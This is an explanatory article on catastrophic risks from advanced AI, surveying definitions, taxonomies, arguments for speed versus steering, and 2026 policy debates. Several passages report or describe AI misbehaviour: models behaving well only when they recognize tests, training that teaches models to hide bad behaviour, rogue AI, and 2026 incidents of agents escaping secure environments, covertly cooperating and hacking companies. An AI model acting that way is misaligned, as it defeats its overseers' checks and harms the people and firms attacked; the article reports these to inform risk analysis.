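# Catastrophic risks from advanced AI and the case for steering its development

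## What counts as an AI catastrophe and what steering means

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems, or people using them, will do harm on the scale of a society or the whole world, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control over events. Writers speculated about these dangers long before they became a practical concern. Companies are now investing hundreds of billions of dollars in more capable AI, and researchers, executives and officials disagree about how dangerous it is. Much of the argument is about steering, which means deliberately influencing which AI people build, in what order, how fast and under what safeguards, to reach a better outcome.

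### Ordinary harm, catastrophe and existential catastrophe

Most of the harm AI has done so far is ordinary in scale. When a lender's model wrongly turns down applicants from one group, it harms them, but a court can order compensation and the lender can repair or scrap the model. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) put cases like this in their lowest category of severity, along with crashes of self-driving cars and software failures that black out a region.

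Some researchers reserve the word "catastrophic" for widespread harm that reaches roughly a tenth of the world's population. For example, a small group could use AI to design and release a pathogen that killed hundreds of millions of people. Survivors could still rebuild, as Europe did after the Black Death killed a third of its inhabitants, and governments could study what went wrong and prepare better. An existential catastrophe allows no recovery. If AI systems took over government and industry and nobody could ever remove them, humanity would permanently lose its say over its future, even if few people died. Because there would be no second attempt, some researchers want to spend effort on preventing even unlikely existential catastrophes.

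Definitions of AI catastrophe set very different thresholds. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes catastrophe in terms of several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), which applies to developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time), sets a much lower threshold. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, and it excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The bill's definition therefore leaves out a slow loss of human influence, which involves no single incident, and the federal government's lawful use of AI to entrench itself.

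Risk estimates also depend on where the bar for catastrophe is set. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds, with a chance to read one another's reasons and revise. Catastrophe here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, an amount that one very bad hurricane can cause. On average the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if nobody added new safeguards, and five of them a chance above 10% even with practical safeguards in place. The same paper cites a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%. The two results are compatible because extinction is a far more severe outcome than the catastrophes the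 experts rated.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard definition of existential risk. It covers anything that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time, or ruin most of that life's chances of a good future for ever. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) sorts risks by scope (how many people are affected) and severity (how badly). Existential risks are those where the damage is crushing and extends to all or almost all future generations. Humanity could also suffer an existential catastrophe without going extinct. It might never develop its technology fully, develop it in a way that is irremediably bad, or make a good start and later ruin its prospects. One of Bostrom's examples of the first outcome, permanent stagnation, is a stable world regime that blocks further technological change. By that standard, a ban on advanced AI that no later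 generation could lift might itself be an existential catastrophe, so the definition does not automatically support stopping the technology.

Bostrom takes the reason for singling out these risks from fellow philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would also prevent all future people from living. He believed most people would see it the other way round. Bostrom estimates that at least 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. He multiplies a billion years by a billion people and divides by a lifespan of about a hundred years. The estimate matters only to readers who give moral weight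 to people who may never exist, and many do not.

Specialists have not settled on a definition of existential catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether to define it by how things actually turn out or by the prospects at the time, and whether the loss is one of potential or of expected value. For example, a dictatorship sustained by AI surveillance might have a 99% chance of lasting forever but happen to collapse. It would count as an existential catastrophe if judged by the prospects of the people living under it, but not if judged by the actual outcome.

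### Rowing and steering

In his 2021 Cold Takes blog post *Rowing, Steering, Anchoring, Equity, Mutiny*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared the world to a ship and described five ways people try to improve it. Rowing helps the ship reach its current destination faster, through science, technology and economic growth. Steering takes it to a better destination, which requires some idea of what lies ahead. The other three are anchoring (holding the ship in place), equity (making relations among the people aboard fairer) and mutiny (challenging who runs the ship and why).

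Karnofsky acknowledges that history favours rowing, or advancing wealth and technology, over steering. Nobody in the year 0 could have known that more wealth and technology would make life better, yet life does seem to have improved for the vast majority over the last couple of hundred years. Steering has a poor record. Communism claimed to aim at a long-term utopia, and people who have looked for cases where someone foresaw a development more than ten or twenty years away and successfully changed its course have found little. Karnofsky still favours steering because some obstacles, such as climate change and advanced AI, are now visible far in advance. People had little to guide them in the past, but steering near a turning point could shape the long-term future. The argument therefore depends on whether people can foresee the turning point posed by advanced AI well enough to act on it.

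Two uses of the same AI illustrate the difference between rowing and steering. Suppose one team uses a model to discover a cancer drug. This is rowing, because it speeds up the arrival of something people already want. Insurers and health services will pay for every dose, so investors have good reason to fund the work. Another team uses the model to build a safeguard against an AI-assisted pandemic, perhaps a system that screens synthetic DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Both teams are doing good, but the safeguard has no obvious customer. If it prevents an outbreak, it protects everyone on Earth, including those who paid nothing, so each possible buyer can wait for somebody else to pay. The safeguard is also hard to sell because, when it works, there is no visible event to show buyers.

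The survey by Saeri and colleagues suggests that AI risk resembles what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. The experts judged AI users and the general public most exposed to harm, and assigned most responsibility for preventing it to developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. The people who can reduce the danger are therefore mostly not the people who would bear it.

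Governments do pay for some protection, such as vaccines and air defence, and in 2025 several AI companies chose to add safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Some products serve ordinary customers and also protect against catastrophe, as a drug that works against many viruses would. Advocates of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, start from the shortage of customers for protection and try to supply money or rules where the market does not.

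### Kinds of catastrophe

Many classifications start from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which names four sources of danger: malicious use, competitive races, organizational accidents and rogue AI. The paper treats surveillance that irreversibly concentrates power as a form of malicious use, and the gradual loss of human influence through growing dependence on AI as a result of competitive races. Later writers list concentration of power and loss of human influence as separate categories, and so does the table.

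| Kind of catastrophe | How it would come about | Who intends harm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People use AI to do mass harm, for instance by designing a pathogen | The attackers |
| Competitive race | Companies or armies skip safety work, or hand decisions to AI, for fear that rivals will get ahead | Usually no one |
| Organizational accident | A developer mishandles a dangerous system or lets it leak, much as complex organizations failed at Chernobyl and in the Challenger disaster | No one |
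| Rogue AI | AI systems pursue goals their developers did not want, and people cannot correct them | Perhaps the AI itself |
| Concentration of power | A small group uses AI to watch and control everyone else, and nobody can remove it | The group seeks power, whatever else it intends |
| Gradual loss of human influence | People hand work and decisions to AI step by step until they no longer shape the economy or politics | No one |

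The malicious use and rogue AI rows describe who or what does the damage, while the rows on races and accidents explain why the safeguards failed and can contribute to either. If a company hurrying to beat a rival neglected its security, and thieves copied its model and a terrorist group ended up with it, the case would fit several rows. Grey and Segerie address this problem by reducing the main causes to three. Misuse is deliberate harm by people. Misalignment is the failure of an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Systemic risk arises when AI spreads through a society and changes it in ways no single actor chose. They treat races and accidents as "amplifiers", which make all three more likely and more severe. This arrangement seems better for anyone deciding what to do, since a measure that slows a race could reduce several dangers at once.

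Chin instead split loss of control into a sudden kind and a gradual kind. In the sudden kind, AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop them. In the gradual kind, people end up with little say even though every system may do exactly what its user asks. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) considers only futures in which all or almost all humans die, and sorts them by who, if anyone, meant to kill: no one, a state, an institution, an individual or an AI. In its story where no one meant to kill, language models begin by handling business letters. Robots then take over most work and gain legal rights, humans become a minority of consumers and voters, and solar panels for machines replace farmland because they earn more. Most people starve. The paper presents this as a possibility to avoid, and the story gives no evidence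 of how likely such a future is. It does show that a classification based on villains and malfunctions would miss a whole class of outcomes.

Concentration of power is the hardest risk to classify, because governments and companies already hold a great deal of power and having more is not in itself a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration has to explain how the influence turns harmful and why courts, elections or rivals fail to correct it. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues consulted still ranked power centralization among the five most severe risks. It was also one of the five risks for which they put the chance of catastrophe above 10% even with safeguards in place.

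### From early warnings to an international report

People worried about machines escaping their makers before computers existed, as in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces how this worry became a field of research. In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could in turn build a better one. This process is now called recursive self-improvement. Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vernor Vinge warned in 1993 that the result might be human extinction. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded an institute to build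 safe advanced AI, but it later turned to the dangers instead. Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal would tend to protect itself and gather resources, and Bostrom drew these ideas together in the book *Superintelligence*. This work was theoretical until the success of deep learning after 2012, in which networks of simple units learn from large amounts of data, gave researchers real systems to test.

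On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that brought the risk of extinction from AI to wide public attention. The statement called for reducing that risk to be "a global priority", on a level with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not. The signatures showed that people building the technology shared the concern. The statement did not estimate the probability of extinction or propose a plan for reducing the risk.

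Its comparison with nuclear war can be read in two ways. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said in the press release that the world had successfully cooperated to reduce nuclear risk. In their overview of the same year, Hendrycks and colleagues credited luck more than wisdom, citing Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who talked a submarine captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo in October 1962. Anyone who uses the nuclear age as a precedent for steering AI has to say how much of the outcome was due to cooperation and how much to luck.

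Governments took up the subject at a summit in Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 and commissioned a shared scientific assessment, whose first edition appeared in January 2025. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), drew on over 100 experts and an advisory panel that more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated. It covers only "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition had covered. It groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The report recommends no policies, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench useless rules if they act early or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof.

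That report drew on evidence published before December 2025 and judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes later incidents involving agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. These incidents fell well short of a permanent loss of control. In July, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had already warned, as the central message of its *Preliminary Report*, that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

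As of December 2026, agents do valuable work in software and science, according to *The State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by an investor in the field (Benaich, 2026). AI has also solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. Frontier models are now good enough at hacking that the US government asked Anthropic to restrict access to two of them and had OpenAI limit the preview of another while officials assessed it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta*).

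### Four views and what divides them

People who accept all of these facts still draw different conclusions, and most hold something close to one of four positions. Some want to develop AI as fast as possible because it could bring cures and wealth, and they think delay also harms people. Others would build advanced AI but steer it, putting protective work first and slowing down where the danger is greatest. A third group would stop before superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, because they doubt that anyone could control it. A fourth group sees AI as an ordinary technology that will spread gradually and that societies can manage with the kinds of institutions they already have, and they doubt that the ship in Karnofsky's metaphor is near any special crossroads.

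People disagree partly about whether AI could help a few people cause mass harm, escape human control, concentrate power, or slowly displace human decisions. A person may fear one of these and dismiss another. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps public speakers' arguments about AI risk, lists eight who hold that AI is a tool without a will of its own, so any danger to civilization comes from human misuse. Their opponents mostly accept that misuse is dangerous but think autonomous systems are dangerous too. The two sides could agree on guarding against pandemics and still disagree about whether to halt the training of a more capable model.

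Even if everyone agreed about the dangers, people would still disagree about how much risk the benefits are worth, and whether to count people who do not yet exist. They would also disagree about whether development goes wrong by default, or whether customers, courts and ordinary politics will supply the missing safeguards without a special effort. Another dispute is whether anyone can slow or redirect AI at all. Someone who thinks the technology is very dangerous, but believes that no agreement to slow it would hold, may want a trusted country or company to build it first, and so push for rapid development as hard as any optimist.

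## The case for developing AI as fast as possible

Supporters of rapid development argue that delaying AI would lead to more deaths, because more capable AI might help doctors cure conditions that are killing people now. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year, most of them from disease and ageing. If AI could eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in about six million more. That holds even if the cures come ten years after the AI that discovers them, because delaying the AI by a year would still delay the cures by a year. Delay would lead to fewer extra deaths where hospitals lack money or clinical trials run slowly, because earlier AI would bring cures forward by much less.

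### Superintelligence as risky surgery

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is deciding whether to have bypass surgery. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising chance of dying each day. Surgery carries a much larger chance of immediate death, but success would bring many years of better health. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon may make sense, provided the patient survives the wait. Critics often liken building superintelligence to Russian roulette instead, but Bostrom objects that a healthy person loses nothing by refusing to play, whereas humanity would lose something by not building superintelligence.

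In this comparison, everyone alive is the patient, since most of them will die within a few decades without a radical change in medicine. Bostrom adds that a world without superintelligence would still face war, new bioweapons and other dangerous technologies, which a superintelligence that did what people wanted could help to counter. Since no available path is free of risk, he thinks it makes sense to compare the dangers of each. Counting only people now alive, he calculates that even high chances of disaster would be worth accepting in return for much longer lives.

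Unlike a patient who consents to surgery and risks only their own life, a company that launched superintelligence would risk everyone's lives, including those of people who refused. Bostrom accepts that people's interests differ. The old and the sick have little time to wait, and the poor have less to lose, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than someone young, healthy and comfortable. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of public policy do, strengthens the case for speed. One objection is that people over seventy have already had a full life, so the young have a stronger claim to safety. Bostrom replies that extra years in old age seem unattractive largely because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might relieve.

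Even Bostrom favours speed only up to a point. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers would move quickly until they had a sufficiently capable system, then be ready to delay full deployment for a while, which would let researchers test the actual system. He is warier of earlier pauses. A premature pause might look pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again, or work might shift to less careful countries. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advanced abruptly when it ended.

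Bostrom would wait much longer if medicine found a way to slow ageing without superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does today. Bostrom models this possibility but does not estimate how likely it is, which leaves a large gap in the argument for haste.

### The promised benefits

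In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes in detail what advanced AI might achieve. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for weeks, with millions of copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it would do in its first five to ten years.

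Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, and many could have come earlier. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei infers that biology is mainly short of talent, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because cells take time to grow and experiments take time to run.

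On this basis he expects doctors to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease and cure most mental illness. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more and the human lifespan could double to about 150 years. He is less sure about poverty, since corruption and weak institutions limit how much good advice can help. In his "dream scenario", poor countries' economies grow by 20% a year. He sees no strong reason to think AI will advance peace or democracy, because autocrats could also use it to improve their propaganda and surveillance.

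Amodei calls all of this educated guesswork. AI's recent successes in mathematics fit part of his description, but mathematicians, unlike medical researchers, do not have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. He also did not write the essay as a plea for speed. He argued that market forces would bring many of the benefits anyway, and explained that he talked mostly about the risks because people could still do something about them. By September 2026 he was proposing a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

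### What trials have measured so far

The benefits researchers have measured are more modest. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though chance could explain that difference. In interim results, AI also reduced the work of reading scans by 44%.

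This is good evidence that AI can improve medical care, although better detection does not show how many lives it will save. Researchers also had to follow the women after screening to count the cancers it had missed, and Amodei expects even very capable AI to face this kind of wait. The tool they tested was built to read scans, and hospitals could keep using tools like it even if nobody built superintelligence. The trial therefore supports adopting AI quickly in medicine more than it supports racing to build the most powerful systems.

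Trials of AI tutors in 2026 had mixed results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) found that eight weeks of teacher-led use of the Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a year of typical progress. The stronger students gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), a study of 18 middle schools in Tennessee, found that the Khan Academy learning site produced similar small gains with or without an AI tutor, and that students seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), which covered 30 instructors at a US university, found that among sections of the same course, access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

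The best result came from the trial in which teachers led the sessions, but the three trials differed in too many other ways to show that the teachers caused it. A more capable model would not have helped the Tennessee students who never opened it. Advocates of speed can fairly reply that these trials tested early products, and that their hopes rest on future systems that do research themselves.

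### Growth as protection

Techno-optimists argue more broadly that technology and economic growth make societies safe. Rich countries can afford strong buildings, vaccines and clean water, so an earthquake or an epidemic usually kills fewer people there. The investor Marc Andreessen took this view in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which calls deaths that AI could have prevented, if nobody had held it back, "a form of murder". Many people think this goes too far. Shutting a working cancer laboratory comes closer to harming patients than declining to fund one, which only fails to save them. A ban on AI looks more like shutting a working laboratory, but its defenders would compare it to shutting one that might leak a plague.

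Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and takes the idea further. Its founders treat the spread of intelligence and growing energy use as a natural process that people should help along. Some of its followers would welcome a future in which machines succeed humans. Someone who wants fast AI to cure a parent's cancer might oppose the same regulation as these followers, but would be horrified by that future.

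Economists have made the link between growth and safety more precise. Bostrom describes a 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten that period. For example, if a society runs a 0.1% risk of destroying itself every year for a century before it can afford to be safe, its total risk is about 9.5%. Cutting the dangerous period to 50 years through faster growth would lower the total to about 7%, even if the yearly risk rose by half.

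This calculation holds because the danger in the example builds up year by year. If most of the danger comes from a single event, such as the launch of a superintelligence, faster growth may only make that event happen sooner. The economist Charles Jones also showed in 2016 that, under some assumptions, the same tendency of richer people to value safety more can make it best to restrain growth. Techno-optimists therefore need to show that AI will reduce other dangers by more than the danger it adds.

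### The fear of falling behind

Governments also want speed because they fear what a rival would do with a lead. But rivalry can also lead both sides to skip precautions. In his 2024 essay, Amodei urged a coalition of democracies to scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their adversaries. He thought AI in the hands of authoritarian states was "too terrible to contemplate".

US President Donald Trump has prominently supported this view. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed. Trump answered the next day that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there because "whoever wins AI wins", as *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reported. He accepted that some regulation was needed, without giving details, and said that winning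 would help address the risks.

A day later Trump was much harsher, calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity "a HOAX" and saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, in posts quoted in the Daily News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers* (2026). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, traces his enthusiasm to a race America is winning, a huge construction programme and a booming stock market. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has blamed the alarm about AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". On 24 September, before meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, Trump said that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

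His tone then softened. By early October he had announced that AI companies had signed a voluntary accord to police themselves, and he set up a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". Its stated aims are to keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). In November, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Ten days after that report he told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had bad elements that needed careful management. In the same speech, covered in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), he said that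 "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

Over two months, Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to calling it manageable, but he still opposed strict rules. His administration has nonetheless intervened when it saw a threat. It temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, and in November it issued a rule to limit Chinese companies' access to American chips in data centres abroad. Its policy of speeding up American AI while slowing China's makes sense if the main danger is what China would do with a lead. The policy helps much less if developers cannot control what they build, because an American system that escaped control could be as dangerous as a Chinese one.

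### Small risks, large risks and lost time

People who favour speed disagree about how dangerous AI is. Trump and Sacks think critics have greatly exaggerated the danger. Others doubt that a joint slowdown is the right answer. One of them is Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who has pushed back against the idea, according to ABC News. Anyone who favours speed because the risk seems small should become less confident each time AI systems get out of their developers' control, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer of 2026.

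Bostrom instead takes the risk seriously and thinks the benefits may justify it. He would wait longer if there were evidence of greater danger, though in most of his models the delay would be years rather than generations. He also has good reason to want more safety research, since it improves the odds of a good outcome. The two camps might work together against a permanent ban but disagree about whether a company should delay a launch to run more tests.

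The main objection to both is that a delayed benefit can still arrive, whereas extinction is permanent. If a cure for cancer comes ten years late, every later generation can still have it. Bostrom himself notes that when he counted the interests of all possible future people in 2003, his work supported even very long delays if they lowered existential risk.

Supporters of speed reply that some people would die before a delayed benefit arrived. A woman of 80 who dies in the eighth year of a ten-year pause never gets the cure, and at today's rate roughly 620 million people would die during that pause. This argument is strongest on a person-affecting view, which judges choices only by their effects on people who exist now. But even on that view, a failed launch would kill the woman too, along with her children and grandchildren, so whether she should want the pause depends on how much safer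 it would make the launch.

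## The case for building advanced AI while steering it

People who want to build advanced AI and steer it accept both the benefits that advocates of speed describe and the dangers that advocates of stopping warn about. They think some company or government will build the technology whatever anyone else decides, so it matters a great deal who leads and how careful they are. They conclude that developers who fear the dangers should stay at the frontier and use their position to make AI safer. Anthropic is the best-known company to follow this strategy. Its critics reply that the argument is very convenient for a company that wants to win.

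### Racing through a minefield

*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes a company that is close to building extremely powerful AI but cannot be sure the AI is safe. Launching it quickly could cause a global catastrophe, but waiting could let a less careful rival cause one. Karnofsky compares this to a race across a minefield where a single mine could endanger all the runners.

The dangers are also hard to see. Developers who penalize a model for bad behaviour may unintentionally train it to hide that behaviour until people can no longer stop it. Making AI safe enough to sell could therefore take much less work than making it reliably safe. Karnofsky adds that the situation would be nerve-wracking even if safety added only 10% to a project's cost, because so many developers might try to build powerful systems and some would not spend the extra money.

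He hopes that careful developers can always contain careless ones, either by stopping them from launching dangerous AI or by limiting the damage. This would probably require powerful AI. For example, if careful developers had already used their systems to find and fix security flaws in widely used software, a hostile system of similar ability would have fewer ways to break in. If careful developers stopped building powerful AI, the careless ones would have the most powerful systems and nobody could contain them.

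A lead helps only if the developer uses some of it for safety work. A company six months ahead of its rivals could test a new model for four months and still release it first, but a company one month ahead could not. Karnofsky therefore wants rivals to make a deal or even merge if both would prefer to go slowly, though they would have to avoid breaking antitrust law. He also wants developers to share their safety methods widely but guard their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them would have the model. Eventually governments might have to watch for dangerous projects around the world and stop them, in the worst case by force.

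Ordinary commercial incentives would not lead companies to do most of this. The plan also depends on leaders willing to lower their own chances of winning to improve everyone's odds. Karnofsky warns that a developer could easily convince itself that its systems were safer than other people's and that it should go ahead.

By July 2025 he had joined Anthropic. In an interview that month with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, he rejected the common idea that all developers want to slow down but feel forced to race. He thought people were taking far more risk than they should, and that if they stayed reckless, the chance of a good outcome was about 50%. If some developers would race even without pressure from competitors, a deal between companies would be harder to reach than he had hoped in his earlier essay, and it would matter more that careful developers keep up.

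### Amodei's dangers and remedies

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei returns to the "country of geniuses" from his 2024 essay. He asks readers to imagine 50 million of these geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. He lists five things a national security adviser should worry about and suggests remedies for each.

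| Danger | Example | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts on aims of its own | A model behaves well in tests because it recognizes them as tests | Train models on a written set of values, study their inner workings, monitor them in use and publish the problems |
| Individuals cause mass destruction | A model guides an untrained person through making a biological weapon | Block such requests, screen orders for synthetic DNA, build defences against outbreaks |
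| Governments or companies seize power | A handful of people command an army of drones | Keep advanced chips from China, arm democracies within limits, outlaw mass surveillance of citizens |
| Economic disruption | Half of entry-level office jobs disappear within one to five years | Track job losses, move staff to new work, tax the winners |
| Indirect effects | People come to depend on AI that tells them what to do all day | Use trustworthy AI to foresee and prevent such problems |

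Amodei rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power, and thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. But he admits that some remedies conflict. Careful testing takes time, which could make it harder to keep democracies ahead of autocracies, another of his goals. Drones that defend a democracy could help its government crush dissent, and an overreaction to terrorism could produce a surveillance state. He counts AI companies, including his own, among those who might abuse their power, because they control large data centres and could influence many millions of users.

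In January 2026, Amodei wanted governments to start with transparency laws, which make developers disclose how they test their models and what they find. Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he called for much stronger rules. The biggest change in between was the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much damage frontier AI could do to computer security. He expected serious biological risks to follow soon.

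Amodei models his proposed rules on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aeroplanes. Independent testers would check the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei would limit this power to those four dangers and add protections against arbitrary decisions, to stop officials from using it against companies they disliked.

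He wants regulators to move faster in other fields. Drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the approval process in the United States and Europe, and he fears that a surge of drugs discovered with AI would overwhelm it. He suggests that agencies decide now what evidence they would need before accepting a computer simulation in place of an animal test. He would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, and give anyone facing government action access to AI at least as capable as the government's. His programme is more selective than either racing or stopping, because it would speed up some uses of AI and restrict others.

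Amodei accepts that governments may soon need stricter rules if the most powerful AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes. He does not want them written yet because, in Anthropic's experience, a fixed list of safety requirements can make a company spend nearly all its effort on things that hardly matter while missing some of the largest risks. This is a reasonable warning about badly designed rules, but it comes from a company the rules would bind.

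### Why Amodei thinks stopping would fail

In the January essay, Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the basic recipe is simple and depends heavily on large amounts of data and computing power. If one company stopped, others would build the same thing nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop or to enforce an agreement. The technology could also earn trillions of dollars a year, which makes any restrictions hard to pass.

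He did see room for a slight slowdown. If democracies refused to sell advanced chips and chip-making machines to China, they could delay its progress by a few years, then spend some of that time building their own AI more carefully. Common rules could restrain the race among their own companies. In September, he made the case for a coordinated slowdown in two essays titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

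The January argument has some internal tension. If a few countries control the supply of chips tightly enough to hold China back for years, they might also use that control to enforce a wider halt. Amodei could answer that democracies can restrict their exports without China's consent, whereas a halt would have to bind everyone, including the democracies. That makes export controls easier than a halt, but it doesn't show that a halt is impossible.

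### Changing the order of inventions

Another way to steer is to change the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom proposed this in 2002, in a passage that *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes in full. He thought that governments probably could not prevent the development of a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban would stop everyone. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, since a few violations do little harm, but not for a machine that could copy itself in the wild, since one violation might be fatal.

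People can influence how quickly each technology develops, and perhaps which comes first. Bostrom defined differential technological development as trying to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this would mean speeding up work on vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

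In 2022 the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea into a principle for funders and governments. They distinguished three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. It can make the risky technology safer, for example by detecting deception in an AI model. It can defend against the harm, as software that repairs security holes does. Or it can replace the risky technology. For example, a narrow model for designing drugs could be used instead of a general agent that could also design weapons.

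Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, offered his own version in the 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*. He called it "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, in answer to the e/acc movement. Buterin shares that movement's enthusiasm for technology but favours inventions that make defence easier than attack, such as systems for cleaning indoor air and more secure software. He also wants defences that people can use without handing control to a central authority. That aim is in some tension with a strategy that relies on one careful company or group of countries staying ahead of everyone else.

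### An early warning for pandemics

Suppose AI tools that can help someone redesign a virus will be widely available in three years, but a network that spots new pathogens by reading the genetic material in sewage will take five years to build. Attackers would have the tools for two years before the warning system was ready. Funders could close the gap by paying to finish the network sooner, developers could keep the most dangerous functions out of their products for two more years, or the two groups could do some of each.

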